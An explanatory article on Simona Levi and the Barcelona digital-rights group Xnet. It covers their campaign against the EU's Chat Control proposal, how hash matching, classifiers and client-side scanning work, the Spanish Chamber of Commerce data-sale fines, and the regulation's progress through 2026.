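# Simona Levi and Xnet against mass surveillance, Chat Control and facial recognition

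## Who Simona Levi and Xnet are

Simona Levi is an Italian-born theatre director and activist who has lived in Barcelona since 1990. In 2008 she co-founded Xnet, a non-profit group that campaigns on digital rights: privacy, free expression online, access to culture and the protection of whistleblowers. Levi and Xnet oppose mass surveillance, which monitors whole populations rather than suspects. Their best-documented anti-surveillance campaign opposes an EU law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that the European Commission proposed in May 2022. Critics call it Chat Control because it would allow binding orders that make messaging services search their users' content. Other campaigns concern facial recognition, stored phone and internet records, and spyware in Spain.

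### From the stage to digital rights

Levi trained as an actress and dancer before becoming a director, and a copyright dispute got her involved in internet issues. In *A 24/7 activist, whose campaigning instincts come from the arts*, a profile by the European civil liberties network Liberties, she recalls how the bank La Caixa got YouTube to take down material from *Realidades Avanzadas*, her 2007 play about property speculation, on the grounds that one of its branches appeared in the pictures. Levi called this censorship and began learning copyright law. Spain already had a free-culture movement, but men led it and, by her account, kept women out, so she and others started their own group, eXgae. The name was a play on SGAE, Spain's largest copyright collecting society. SGAE's lawyers objected in 2010, and the group became Xnet.

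Levi was also active in 15M, the protest movement that filled Spanish squares in May 2011. A year later Xnet launched 15MpaRato, a citizens' lawsuit against Rodrigo Rato, the former head of the International Monetary Fund who had chaired the bailed-out bank Bankia. She led it with Sergio Salgado, who handles Xnet's communication and has written two books with her. An anonymous source gave the activists thousands of emails from a former president of Caja Madrid, one of the savings banks that had merged into Bankia. The emails exposed the "black cards", company credit cards that insiders used for untaxed private spending. In *Who we are*, Xnet counts the conviction of 65 politicians and bankers, including Rato, as its first milestone. Those convictions came from the black cards case. In the separate trial over Bankia's stock market listing, Spain's National Court acquitted Rato and the other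 defendants in 2020.

### The turn to private communications

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency and its partners were collecting phone records and internet traffic in bulk. Xnet responded by teaching the public to protect its own communications, because it believed people should be able to secure their rights whatever the law is where they live. In September 2017 it published its *Basic how-to guide for preserving fundamental rights on the Internet* and recommendations on a new protocol to the international Cybercrime Convention. In April 2018 it contributed to a report by the group Privacy International on the weak oversight of surveillance networks that states share.

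The main technical defence against this sort of collection is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, not the company that carries it. Ordinary email is usually encrypted only on its way to and from the company's servers, where the company can read it, search it or hand it to the police. In a typical end-to-end design, each phone generates two linked keys: a public key, which the company passes to other users, and a private key, which stays on the phone. The sender's app combines its own private key with the recipient's public key to compute a secret number. The recipient's app gets the same number by combining its own private key with the sender's public key. The company has neither private key, so it cannot compute the number. Both apps use the number to encrypt and decrypt messages, and the company's servers relay text they cannot read. WhatsApp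 and Signal use end-to-end encryption by default.

This protection has two limits. The message has to be readable on the phones at either end, so anyone who controls either phone or its software can still see it. Encryption also leaves much of the message's metadata exposed, such as who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. Metadata alone can reveal a great deal. If a civil servant and a reporter exchange forty messages on the night before a leak, an investigator can suspect the civil servant without reading them. Metadata also comes in small, regular records, so it is far cheaper than content to store and sort for an entire country.

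Targeted surveillance begins with a suspicion. The police name a person or a phone line, a judge approves the request in most democracies, and the tap covers that line. In mass surveillance, the authorities, or companies acting for them, collect or search the data of everyone who uses a service or walks past a camera, and look for suspects afterwards. Targeted surveillance can still be severe or unlawful. Pegasus, a spyware product for governments, takes over one chosen phone at a time and can copy nearly everything on it. People can also disagree about whether a measure is targeted. If a program checks every message on a service and reports one in a million, its defenders can say that the authorities learn nothing about the other users. Its opponents can say that the program has searched all those users without a reason to suspect any of them, which is the view behind Levi's case against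 Chat Control.

### Drafting laws, and lobbying the people who pass them

Xnet regularly drafts its own proposals, including ones on whistleblower protection and disinformation. In *Interview with Simona Levi, activist and founder of Xnet* (2022), published in the magazine of ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, Levi says she has been writing amendments to laws for years without any specific training. She complains that institutions ask citizens for wish lists but never ask them to amend a bill. Xnet also built an anonymous mailbox for reports of corruption, and Barcelona's city council later adopted a similar one.

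The group turns its campaigns into theatre where it can. The script of *Become a Banker*, Levi's play about the black cards, comes from 447 of the leaked emails. She has since become less enthusiastic about this method, and told Liberties that theatre audiences are too particular a group to bring about real change.

Xnet also works through coalitions. On 9 December 2021 the board of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, announced that it had suspended Xnet's membership. By 28 April 2023 Xnet had left and EDRi had published a notice of its departure.

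Levi also sits on official bodies. Xnet lists her as a member of a working group on digital sovereignty at Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and as a past or present adviser to the Catalan government on digital rights and whistleblowing, among many other roles. These posts give her access, but they also mean she advises a government she is trying to influence, since Spain has a vote on Chat Control.

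That vote matters because of how the EU makes its laws. Under the ordinary procedure, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose a law. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. Parliament settles its position by majority vote. The Council normally needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 countries that together hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Four countries with more than 35% of the population can block a text, so one large state that changes sides may decide the outcome. A proposal becomes law only if Parliament and Council approve identical wording. Their negotiators usually work out that wording with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues, and any deal goes back to both bodies for a final vote. A campaigner can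 therefore press the Commission before it proposes a law, members of Parliament before they vote, or a national government at almost any time. Once adopted, a regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive needs national laws to carry it out.

### A complaint from start to finish

Xnet's best-documented legal case concerns the sale of personal data rather than surveillance. According to Xnet (2025), it began in 2018, when a self-employed worker complained that private firms were selling the details people in Spain must provide to register as self-employed. For many people, these include a home address. Levi and a colleague, Míriam Carles, coordinated an investigation by participants in the university course on technopolitics that Levi co-directs. They published their findings in 2022. That December, Xnet took the matter to the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD), which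 opened an investigation in April 2023.

According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the tax authority collected the data and passed them to the Spanish Chamber of Commerce, a public-law corporation with official duties, for a public census of businesses. The Chamber gave them to Camerdata, which sells databases. The Chamber holds a stake in Camerdata, as its *Cuentas Anuales* for 2024 confirm. Camerdata supplied the names, tax numbers, addresses and telephone numbers of more than 1.6 million people to Informa D&B, a business information firm, which then signed more than 30 contracts to supply them to its own clients. Informa D&B openly names the census, obtained through Camerdata, as its traditional source on the self-employed.

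The AEPD fined the Chamber €500,000 on 15 April 2025, a figure and date that appear in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Chamber of Commerce, Industry, Services and Navigation of Spain*, an entry in a public database of such penalties. As Xnet breaks it down, the sum covers five breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, at €100,000 each:

- The Chamber had no legal basis for giving the data to Camerdata.
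- It allowed commercial use of data that the state had collected for a public census.
- It failed to keep tax numbers and other details confidential.
- It dealt unfairly with people who had provided their data in good faith.
- It did not properly inform them of the transfer.

The agency also ordered the Chamber to stop the transfers within a month of the decision becoming final.

Informa relied on its legitimate interest in using the data, a legal ground the GDPR recognises, and argued that writing to 1.5 million people would take disproportionate effort. PPC Land reports that the AEPD rejected both arguments. Informa could not show that it had ever weighed its interest against those of the people on the list, and it had found no adequate substitute for individual notices. The agency also held that the census being public did not permit anyone to resell it.

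Xnet now advertises the outcome as a fine of over one million euros on the Chamber of Commerce, but the Chamber's fine was €500,000. The total passes one million only when the fines on companies further down the chain are included. Camerdata was fined €260,000, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *CAMERDATA, S.A* entry. Informa's fine of €1.8 million appears in AEPD's *Resolución de 10 de diciembre de 2025* (2025), an official list of fines above one million euros that does not include the Chamber. The three fines add up to €2.56 million. Xnet's announcement of May 2025 understates the total of the five fines it lists, giving €1,518,000 instead of €2,038,000.

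MLex's *Spanish chamber of commerce fined EUR500,000 for data rule violation* (2025) reports that the AEPD announced the fine on the Chamber on 28 August 2025. Organisations can ask the agency to reconsider a decision or challenge it before the National Court. Neither Xnet nor MLex reports whether the Chamber did so, so it is unclear whether the fine still stands.

### Who controls the tools

In the ICIP interview, Levi credits the internet with letting citizens watch their representatives closely and giving marginalised groups a way to organise. But she warns against treating technology as a cure-all, since the human factor always matters more. She wants technology to spread power more widely. Citizens would amend bills with the same responsibility as members of parliament, and could withdraw their vote from representatives who abandon their programme. Referendums would be a last resort,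 because a yes-or-no choice polarises people.

Since 2019 Levi has led an Xnet plan to replace large technology companies' products in schools with a suite of free software called DD, which eleven schools in Barcelona have used since 2021. The plan led to her report *Proposal for a Sovereign and Democratic Digitalisation of Europe*, which the EU Publications Office issued in 2021 at the request of the European Parliament's president. In 2024 she published a book, *Digitalización democrática*, subtitled "digital sovereignty for the people". Liberties describes the aim of this work as replacing Big Tech's tools with ones that people create, own and maintain themselves.

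Her claims about surveillance are more sweeping. She told ICIP that violations such as mass surveillance come from institutions, and that only hacktivists, activists who work through technology, give civil society the means to protect its privacy. The second claim goes too far, since WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, has put end-to-end encryption on far more phones than any activist project. Xnet's own victory for the self-employed also came from a state regulator enforcing an EU law. The Chamber case does fit her suspicion of institutions, though, because a public body let the data out.

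In the same interview, she proposes absolute transparency for institutions and strict privacy for people. This rule explains how someone who publishes a banker's emails can also defend encrypted chats. But the banker's inbox also held private correspondence, and somebody had to decide which messages the public was entitled to read, a difficulty Levi does not address in the interview.

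## How message scanning works and Levi's case against it

Some email and messaging companies already search their users' messages for CSAM voluntarily, under a temporary exception to EU privacy rules called the interim regulation. Chat Control, officially the Child Sexual Abuse (CSA) Regulation, would let the authorities compel them to do so. In *Chat Control and the Repercussions of Mandatory Communication Detection*, Scarsini traces the proposal's legal and technical problems to this move from voluntary to mandatory searching.

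### One photo and one text message

Under the 2022 proposal, a messaging service has to assess how likely offenders are to use it for abuse, then reduce that risk. If a national authority still sees a significant risk, it can ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order, which requires the service to search. The court or body has to weigh the risk against the damage to users' rights. An order can cover known CSAM, new CSAM, grooming (an adult's approach to a child for sexual purposes) or all three. It lasts at most 24 months for images and 12 for grooming.

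Suppose a court has ordered all three kinds of search, and someone sends a photo through an app without end-to-end encryption. The company's server turns the photo into a hash, a string of numbers, and compares it with a list of hashes of known CSAM kept by a new agency, which would be called the EU Centre. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA records the pattern of light and dark instead. The software shrinks the picture, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and measures how sharply the brightness changes in each cell. A resized copy gets nearly the same numbers as the original, and it counts as a match if the difference is small enough. Companies in the EU use both kinds of hash, according to the European Commission's *Informe de la Comisión al Parlamento Europeo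 y al Consejo* (2025), its second report on the interim regulation.

If the photo is not on the list, it goes to a classifier, an AI model trained on labelled examples that gives each new image a score. The company chooses the score at which the software flags an image. Lowering this threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent images, such as family beach photos.

Text messages are harder to check because groomers don't copy one another's sentences, so a list of fingerprints would be useless. A classifier has to judge the whole conversation. If someone asks a girl's age, then whether her parents are home, then for a picture, each message might be innocent on its own. Grooming orders would cover only conversations in which one user is a child, so the service would also need to know which users are children. Companies that scan voluntarily make much the same division between images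 and text. *Regulation EU 2021 1232 Consolidated Proposed Changes* (2026), by Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party MEP and leading opponent of scanning, reproduces the interim regulation, which mentions hashing for images and videos, and classifiers and AI for text or traffic data.

A person may then look at the flagged photo or conversation. The 2022 proposal requires human intervention where necessary, especially for possible errors and possible grooming, but not a check of every flagged image. The company would report the case to the EU Centre, whose staff would discard plainly unfounded reports and send the rest to Europol, the EU's police agency, and to national police. Today's voluntary reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house in the United States.

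### Scanning an encrypted app

None of this scanning works on the server of an end-to-end encrypted app, because the server has only encrypted data. The same photo encrypts differently each time, so the hash of the encrypted version matches nothing on any list, and a classifier can't score it.

Client-side scanning avoids this by moving the check to the phone. The app examines the photo after the user presses "send" but before encrypting it. If the check finds nothing, the app encrypts and sends the photo as usual. If it finds a match, the app can block the photo or report it to the company by a separate route. In *Chat Control is Pure Surveillance State*, Reuter likens this to the state inspecting a picture at the sender's desk before it goes into the envelope.

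The 2022 proposal lets companies choose the technology and does not name client-side scanning. But it covers encrypted services, and a company that cannot read its own traffic has few other ways to obey an order. Supporters can truthfully say that client-side scanning leaves the encryption itself intact, but it lets others learn what flagged messages contain, which users rely on encryption to prevent.

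### How many flags would be wrong

Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms when illegal messages are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier scans one billion messages, of which one in a million is illegal, or 1,000 in total. If it catches 90% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it finds 900 illegal messages and raises about one million false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

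Most flags in the original example are wrong because illegal messages are so rare. Suppose the same classifier searches one million messages from people the police already suspect, and one in a hundred is illegal. It finds 9,000 illegal messages and raises 990 false alarms, so about nine in ten flags are right. To get even half its flags right in the original example, it would have to flag fewer than one innocent message in a million.

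Hash matching may meet that standard. In its 2022 impact assessment, the Commission put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion, an estimate that came from the tool's developers. It also reported an accuracy of 88% for a Microsoft grooming detector, a figure supplied by Microsoft. That could mean that 12% of the flags are wrong or that the tool misclassifies 12% of all conversations, and the second would be far worse.

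In an open letter covered in The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026), 594 security researchers call perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed."

The newest official report cannot settle the dispute. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo sent the European Commission data for 2023 and 2024, but they pooled the errors of all their tools, so nobody can work out separate error rates for hash matching and classifiers. The companies also calculated their rates in different ways, and Microsoft lacked the data to calculate one.

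The companies did count appeals from users in the EU, which give a rough idea of the mistakes that survive to the end of the process:

| Company and year | Cases detected | User appeals | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | 3.6 million items | about 254,500 | about 11,600 |
| Meta, 2024 | 1.5 million items | about 76,900 | about 1,800 |
| Google, 2023 | 635 accounts | 297 | 10 |
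| Google, 2024 | 503 accounts | 216 | 19 |
| Yubo, 2023 | 7,720 accounts | 1,159 | about 50 |
| Yubo, 2024 | 4,484 cases | 31 | 0 |

Meta reversed about 0.3% of its detections in 2023 and 0.1% in 2024. These are not false positive rates, because many people with a good case never appeal and companies can wrongly reject appeals. Yubo's data comes closest to a test of classifiers, because only two of its 7,720 suspensions in 2023 involved known CSAM. Yubo reversed about 0.6% of the 7,720, but that figure covers its whole moderation process, not just the software.

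Microsoft processed more than 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as CSAM, or fewer than three in a million, so the invented base rate is not absurd. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those items would produce nearly 12 million false alarms.

Police also receive many reports they cannot use. Patrick Breyer's *Chat Control*, a dossier against the law, cites former EU commissioner Ylva Johansson for the claim that 75% of flagged chats are not actionable. Germany's federal criminal police found that about 48% of the reports they received in 2024 were irrelevant under German criminal law. Both figures reflect more than software error, because a report can correctly identify an illegal image and still give police no usable lead, and a hash list can contain pictures that are legal in Germany.

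Human review does not always catch a mistake. Xnet's campaign page *#ChatControl* (2025) cites a *New York Times* article about a San Francisco father who photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

### Levi and Salgado's arguments

In *They spy on you through WhatsApp*, published in the Catalan newspaper *Ara* in September 2025, Levi and Salgado (2025) argue that the law would put everyone under surveillance and do nothing for children. Denmark held the Council's rotating presidency at the time and was promoting a new draft. Xnet had already signed CPJ's *Statement to EU countries* (2023), in which NGOs urged governments to reject the proposal.

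Their central claim is that scanning ends the secrecy of communications, which Spain's constitution guarantees unless a court decides otherwise. Defenders of the 2022 proposal can answer that a court or independent body would approve each detection order, but each order would cover all of a service's users, suspected or not. Verfassungsblog's *Thank you very much, your mail is perfectly fine* (2022) makes the same legal objection and quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Xnet also cites. Levi and Salgado add that, according to a leaked German government memo, the Council's own Legal Service still thought the Danish plan violated fundamental rights.

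This is their best argument, though they overstate it. An order would have had a time limit and applied to a particular service. The Danish draft also limited scanning to images, videos and links, excluding message text, so Xnet's slogan about monitoring "intimate conversations" fits the 2022 proposal better.

They also call the technology a security breach in itself. "Breach" is too strong for a scanner that works as intended, but there is good evidence that scanning creates a weakness the app did not have before. A scanner on every phone gives attackers new software to study. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of CSAM hashes before uploading them to its cloud. Within weeks, outsiders had extracted the hashing program and made two different pictures with the same hash. Apple had planned other safeguards against false matches, but abandoned the project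 in 2022. A government could also add other material to the list, and users would have no easy way to find out, because nobody can publish the images behind the hashes.

Levi and Salgado say the law would hurt small companies and distributed systems and benefit monopolies. Large companies already have scanning tools and moderators, and the five that reported to the Commission include Google, Meta and Microsoft. A small firm would have to build or borrow both. The 2022 proposal would reduce this burden, because the EU Centre would offer free detection technology and help small firms pay for part of their risk assessment. This would help distributed systems less, because many independent operators run their servers and no single company can switch on scanning for everyone. The law would probably favour large firms, but that seems unlikely to be its purpose, since Meta's own WhatsApp has campaigned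 against it.

Levi and Salgado write that government and military accounts would escape scanning, which is mostly right. The Danish draft exempted accounts that the state uses for national security, law and order or military purposes. It did not exempt every official. A minister who used WhatsApp for family photos, for example, would have had no special protection. The draft also exempted services closed to the public, such as a company's internal chat, on the grounds that they pose less risk and carry confidential information. Opponents can fairly ask why police accounts need an exemption if scanning is supposed to be safe for everyone else.

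Their worst claim, that the legislation contains "not a single line" on how to prevent and combat child sexual abuse, is false. The 2022 proposal requires services to assess and reduce the risk of abuse before anyone can order a search. App stores must take steps to keep children away from apps with a significant risk of grooming. Victims can learn when someone reports images of them and get help having those images removed. *Chat control decoded*, an overview by the Bavarian research institute bidt, also lists removal orders among the law's tools.

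Levi and Salgado make a better argument when they point to World Health Organization statistics showing that most abusers are people the child knows, such as relatives, friends or neighbours. They want lawmakers to give teachers, paediatricians, social workers and specialised police the means to recognise abuse and respond. The CSA Regulation does little of this because it mainly regulates internet companies. A 2011 EU directive already requires member states to promote training for officials likely to meet child victims, so the omission does not prove that the EU ignores the subject. It is still unclear whether money for scanning would do more good in schools and social services.

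Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who died in 2024, had asked for that shift of attention in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022), which Xnet cites. He doubted that software could reliably recognise grooming, and he wanted governments to start from the needs of children at risk of violence rather than those of intelligence agencies and companies that sell surveillance tools. AI models have improved enormously since he assessed the technology in 2022, but the point about where abuse begins does not depend on how well the software works.

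Levi and Salgado also blame "conservative, technophobic lobbies" for the law. Xnet's references include a *Balkan Insight* investigation into the influence of Thorn, an American child-protection organisation that sells AI software for finding CSAM. A commercial interest in scanning is a reasonable concern, but "technophobic" is a poor description of Thorn.

### The case for scanning

Most abusers know the child, which can also be a reason to scan. A girl whose father abuses her may be too young or too frightened to tell a teacher, and if he shares a picture, it may be the only evidence that leaves the house. A match or a classifier's flag can lead the police to her. For victims whose abuse ended years ago, hash matching can stop strangers from sharing the pictures again, and no person looks at the photos that don't match. On this view, waiting for a suspect before scanning protects adults'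 privacy but fails children whose abuse nobody has noticed.

Child-protection groups have made this case together. In a letter published by ECPAT, an international network against child sexual exploitation, 109 signatories warn that inaction leaves Europe "a safe haven for perpetrators". Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles hashes of confirmed CSAM, have also called for the law. The foundation argues that apps can check for known images before encryption without reading anyone's conversations. European police chiefs made a similar appeal as Meta was bringing end-to-end encryption to Messenger. *Europol s’oposa al desplegament de l’encriptació extrem a extrem?*, a page by the Internet Society's Catalan chapter (ISOC-CAT), which sided with Xnet, reproduces their warning that companies will no longer see offences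 on their own platforms.

Some of the Commission's figures fit that warning. Meta's detections of CSAM in the EU fell from 3.6 million items in 2023 to 1.5 million in 2024, after Messenger began encrypting chats by default in December 2023. The timing suggests that encryption caused the drop but does not prove it. NCMEC's grooming reports linked to the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Part of that rise probably reflects a US law of May 2024 that required companies to report grooming, rather than more abuse.

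It is much harder to show how many children scanning saves. The European Commission says voluntary detection plays a valuable part in finding and rescuing victims, but many governments sent their data late, and some sent only part of it or none. Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* highlights the Commission's admission that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. He takes this as a failure to show that scanning works. The missing data don't show that it fails either, but a government that wants to search everyone's messages should bear the burden of proof.

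Alvy (2026), in *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, reports that the researchers' letter of December 2026 had more than 650 signatures by 2 December and was the fifth such warning since 2023. The signatories also say there is no reliable way to detect new abuse material in end-to-end encrypted communications. They fear that a less democratic government could use the same system to find memes that mock it. They also fear that scanning would inhibit teenagers, for whom they consider sexting a normal part of growing up. A classifier could easily mistake a picture that two 16-year-olds exchange willingly for evidence of exploitation.

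They also compare scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and sends the footage to the police. The comparison fits classifiers, which have to interpret new scenes, better than hash matching, which only looks for copies of files already on a list. Even so, offenders may learn to alter a picture until it no longer matches, and the signatories warn that attackers could incriminate innocent people by making harmless pictures match.

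The signatories want to limit searches to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, which is also the European Parliament's position. A much larger share of the flags would then be correct, for the reason the invented example shows. But these searches would miss the father whom nobody suspects, unless someone reports him or the police find him by other means.

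## Xnet's campaign, Spain's position and the EU law since 2022

Xnet has mostly fought Chat Control alongside other groups. It says it belongs to Stop Scanning Me, a European coalition against the proposal, and it signed the joint statement of 13 September 2023 with more than 80 organisations in all. EDRi coordinated the statement, so Xnet kept cooperating with that network after leaving it. The only other signatories from Spain were ISOC-CAT, The Commoners and OTRAS, a sex workers' union.

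Spain held the Council's rotating presidency at the time, so it was chairing the talks that the signatories, including CPJ, wanted to stop. They believed home affairs ministers were about to adopt a common position, and asked every government to refuse until the law fully protected rights and security online.

After European police chiefs appealed against end-to-end encryption in April 2024, ISOC-CAT endorsed both a statement from Xnet and the position of the Global Encryption Coalition, an international alliance that defends encryption.

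### What Spain wanted

Levi and Salgado say that Spain took one of the most extreme positions in favour of the law from the start. They cite a document leaked in 2023 in which the Interior Ministry said that, ideally, the EU would "legislatively prevent EU-based service providers from implementing end-to-end encryption". The ministry also called automatic detection in private communications "key".

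Wired magazine published the document in May 2023. It was a Council survey of governments' views on encryption, so the sentence records a preference of Spanish officials, not a bill. Spain's position still went further than the Commission's proposal, which would have left encryption legal but made companies find a way to search encrypted messages. Taken literally, Spain's idea would have hurt European firms most, because Signal, which is American, could have kept its encryption while a competitor based in the EU had to give it up.

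Spain was still arguing for broad scanning in November 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article by the volunteer site anoni.net, summarises the evidence for this, a confidential cable of 18 November from Germany's diplomats in Brussels. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming. The article's Chinese edition presents Spain as arguing for this option, so Spain is probably one of them.

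Spain's representative said that Spanish civil society groups had found more than 1,000 videos of child sexual abuse on TikTok. This was a weak argument for searching private messages, because videos that outside groups could find were presumably public or close to it. The videos are a good reason to search public posts, which hardly anyone in the talks opposes.

### Age checks and anonymity

The 2023 signatories also feared that the CSA Regulation would require identity checks to get online, which would shut out anyone without the right documents. Under the 2022 proposal, services would have to know which users are children, which is hard to determine without checking adults too.

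Spain has been building its own age verification system for pornography sites. On 1 July 2024 the government published the technical specifications of Cartera Digital Beta, a phone app that proves its user is an adult. *Digital Beta Wallet, the application that includes the age verification system* (digital.gob.es, 2024) reports that José Luis Escrivá, the minister responsible, justified the app by saying that children first see pornography between the ages of 9 and 11.

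*Age verification system for access to online content* (digital.gob.es, 2024) describes the design. The phone generates a public and a private key and requests a credential from an official issuer, which ties the credential to the public key. When a site requests proof of age, the app creates the proof with the private key, which never leaves the phone. The site verifies the proof and admits or refuses the visitor.

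The site therefore doesn't need the visitor's name. But the issuer has to know who someone is to confirm their age. If the issuer records whose key it certified and the site keeps the key it received, anyone who obtains both records can identify the visitor. Two sites that receive the same key can also tell that they share a visitor. The app makes new keys for each credential, but this helps only if it replaces credentials often.

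That risk, which some people may accept on a pornography site, is more serious on a messaging app, where a whistleblower may need an account that nobody can connect to a name. The Internet Society's *Age Restrictions and Online Safety* (2025) calls for strong safeguards and independent oversight to prevent age checks from leading to data leaks and crime. EDRi wanted mandatory age verification removed from the CSA Regulation.

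### Who blocked compulsory scanning

Levi and Salgado write that "we managed to block" the regulation on 12 December 2024, after an intense campaign by European civil society. They are right about the result, since the Council had no agreed position until November 2025. But the campaign could only put pressure on governments. As Levi and Salgado also explain, a group of governments blocked the text by preventing a qualified majority, and Spain was not in that group.

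Their article of 14 September 2025 lists nine states that had just rejected the Danish plan: Austria, Belgium, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and, after a late decision, Germany. *Chat Control Must Be Stopped* (Privacy Guides, 2025) gives a count from six days earlier that agrees on six of the nine but lists Germany and Luxembourg as undecided and Slovakia as a supporter of the plan. All three could have changed position at the meeting on 12 September, so the two lists don't necessarily conflict.

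Levi and Salgado were too quick to say that Germany had "again stopped the project", because ministers were not due to vote until 14 October. In *La UE continua amb la proposta de “Chat Control”*, the Catalan chapter ISOC-CAT passed on a message from EDRi, which still feared that Germany might give in. EDRi named Germany, France and Italy as the only doubtful countries large enough to stop the law by themselves, and asked supporters to concentrate on them.

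The nine states on Levi and Salgado's list needed Germany to block a text. Together they hold about 40% of the EU's population, above the 35% required, but without Germany they hold about 22%. If Spain had joined the other eight instead, they would have reached only about 33%.

Germany then ruled out scanning without suspicion, and Denmark removed the obligation to scan from its draft. On 26 November 2025 the governments' ambassadors approved the new version as the Council's negotiating mandate. According to Particle.news' *EU Backs Mandate for Child Abuse Online Law, Drops Mandatory Chat Scans*, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Poland opposed it, Italy abstained and Germany's support was decisive. An abstention counts against a text, but the four countries hold only about 28% of the EU's population, too little to block it. Germany would have raised their share to about 46%, which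 is enough.

The wider coalition can reasonably claim some of the credit. Germany and Italy, two of the three governments EDRi singled out, did not support compulsory scanning in the end, though domestic politics may explain that equally well. Xnet's own share is harder to see, because it was best placed to influence Spain, and Spain did not change its position. Xnet contributed by adding a Spanish voice to joint appeals and explaining the law to readers in Spain and Catalonia.

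Even that work was partly out of date by the time of the mandate. Xnet's campaign page is dated 14 November 2025, twelve days earlier, but no dated source in its notes is later than October 2023. Xnet also cites Mullvad, which sells a virtual private network, and Tutanota, which sells encrypted email. Both firms may well be right about the law, but they have a commercial interest in the outcome, as Thorn does on the other side.

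Opponents saw the November mandate as at best a partial win, because it makes voluntary scanning permanent and requires the Commission to assess whether to propose obligations later. Namex, an Italian internet exchange, warns in *The CHAT CONTROL proposal* that scanning would become part of how companies show they are reducing risk, which leaves room for regulators to pressure them to scan. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, reproduces a similar complaint that the text rewards or penalises services according to whether they scan "voluntarily".

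### The law in force today

Voluntary scanning lost its legal protection for nearly four months in 2026. The Commission had proposed in December 2025 to extend the first interim regulation by two years. In March, according to a passage by Patrick Breyer that Tsai added to his post, Parliament voted by a majority of one to reject the automated assessment of unknown material. Parliament and Council failed to agree in time, and the regulation lapsed on 3 April. Some large technology companies kept scanning. Meister (2026) describes this as illegal in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*.

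Governments moved to revive the rule in June, as Euronews reported at the time in *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026). The Council adopted its text on 2 July, Parliament voted on 9 July and the Council gave its final approval on 22 July. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, attributes the passage through Parliament to a political manoeuvre by its president, Roberta Metsola.

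The new law, *Reglamento (UE) 2026/1881* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), took effect on 31 July 2026 and applies until 3 April 2028. It suspends EU rules on the confidentiality of communications for companies that choose to look for known CSAM, new CSAM or grooming. These companies must still comply with the GDPR, and a person must confirm any new material or suspected grooming before the company reports it.

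The regulation excludes audio and messages to which end-to-end encryption applies, has applied or will apply. Because of the words "will apply", a company can't use this exception to scan a photo on the phone before the app encrypts it. The 2021 regulation excluded only audio.

The regulation may also produce some of the evidence that both sides lack. By 1 February 2027 companies must report the error rates of their different technologies. By 1 August 2027 governments must publish how many children the scanning helped to identify and how many offenders the courts convicted. Companies and governments both reported poorly under the old rule, so the new reports may also be poor.

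### All users or only suspects

The permanent law has been in trilogue since December 2025. The three institutions started from very different positions:

| | Commission, 2022 | Council, 2025 | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the authorities compel a search? | Yes | No, companies decide | Yes |
| Whose messages? | All users of the service | Any user | Suspects |
| Who approves it? | A court or independent body | Nobody in advance | A judge |
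| What material? | Known, new and grooming | Known, new and grooming | Known only |
| End-to-end encrypted messages? | Included | Excluded | Excluded |

Parliament's negotiators think the Council's plan is illegal. Markéta Gregorová, the Czech Pirate Party member who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court. The Council's own lawyers largely agree. According to Meister, they objected to the spring 2026 draft because it still involved a general search of private communications, but saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

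Governments respond that if the police already suspect someone, they can demand that person's data from the company and examine it themselves, so it is unclear what a detection order would add. The Council also worries that searches limited to individual users would find less abuse than voluntary scanning does now. That is probably true, but it does not determine whether searching everybody is lawful.

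In the autumn, Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, proposed a compromise based on "search plans", in which a company would set out its technology and its safeguards against errors. Searches would cover "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. A part of a service could include millions of people, so the wording offered Parliament very little. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that even Germany's negotiators did not understand what a search plan was. The sixth trilogue, on 29 September, ended with a deal on the tasks of the EU Centre but none on private chats. Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, thanked civil society and Parliament for stopping a deal on chats.

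The Council had little room to compromise. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), written for a Swedish internet rights group, cites the presidency's report that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments rejected orders against specific users, and others rejected any order that could lead to indiscriminate scanning.

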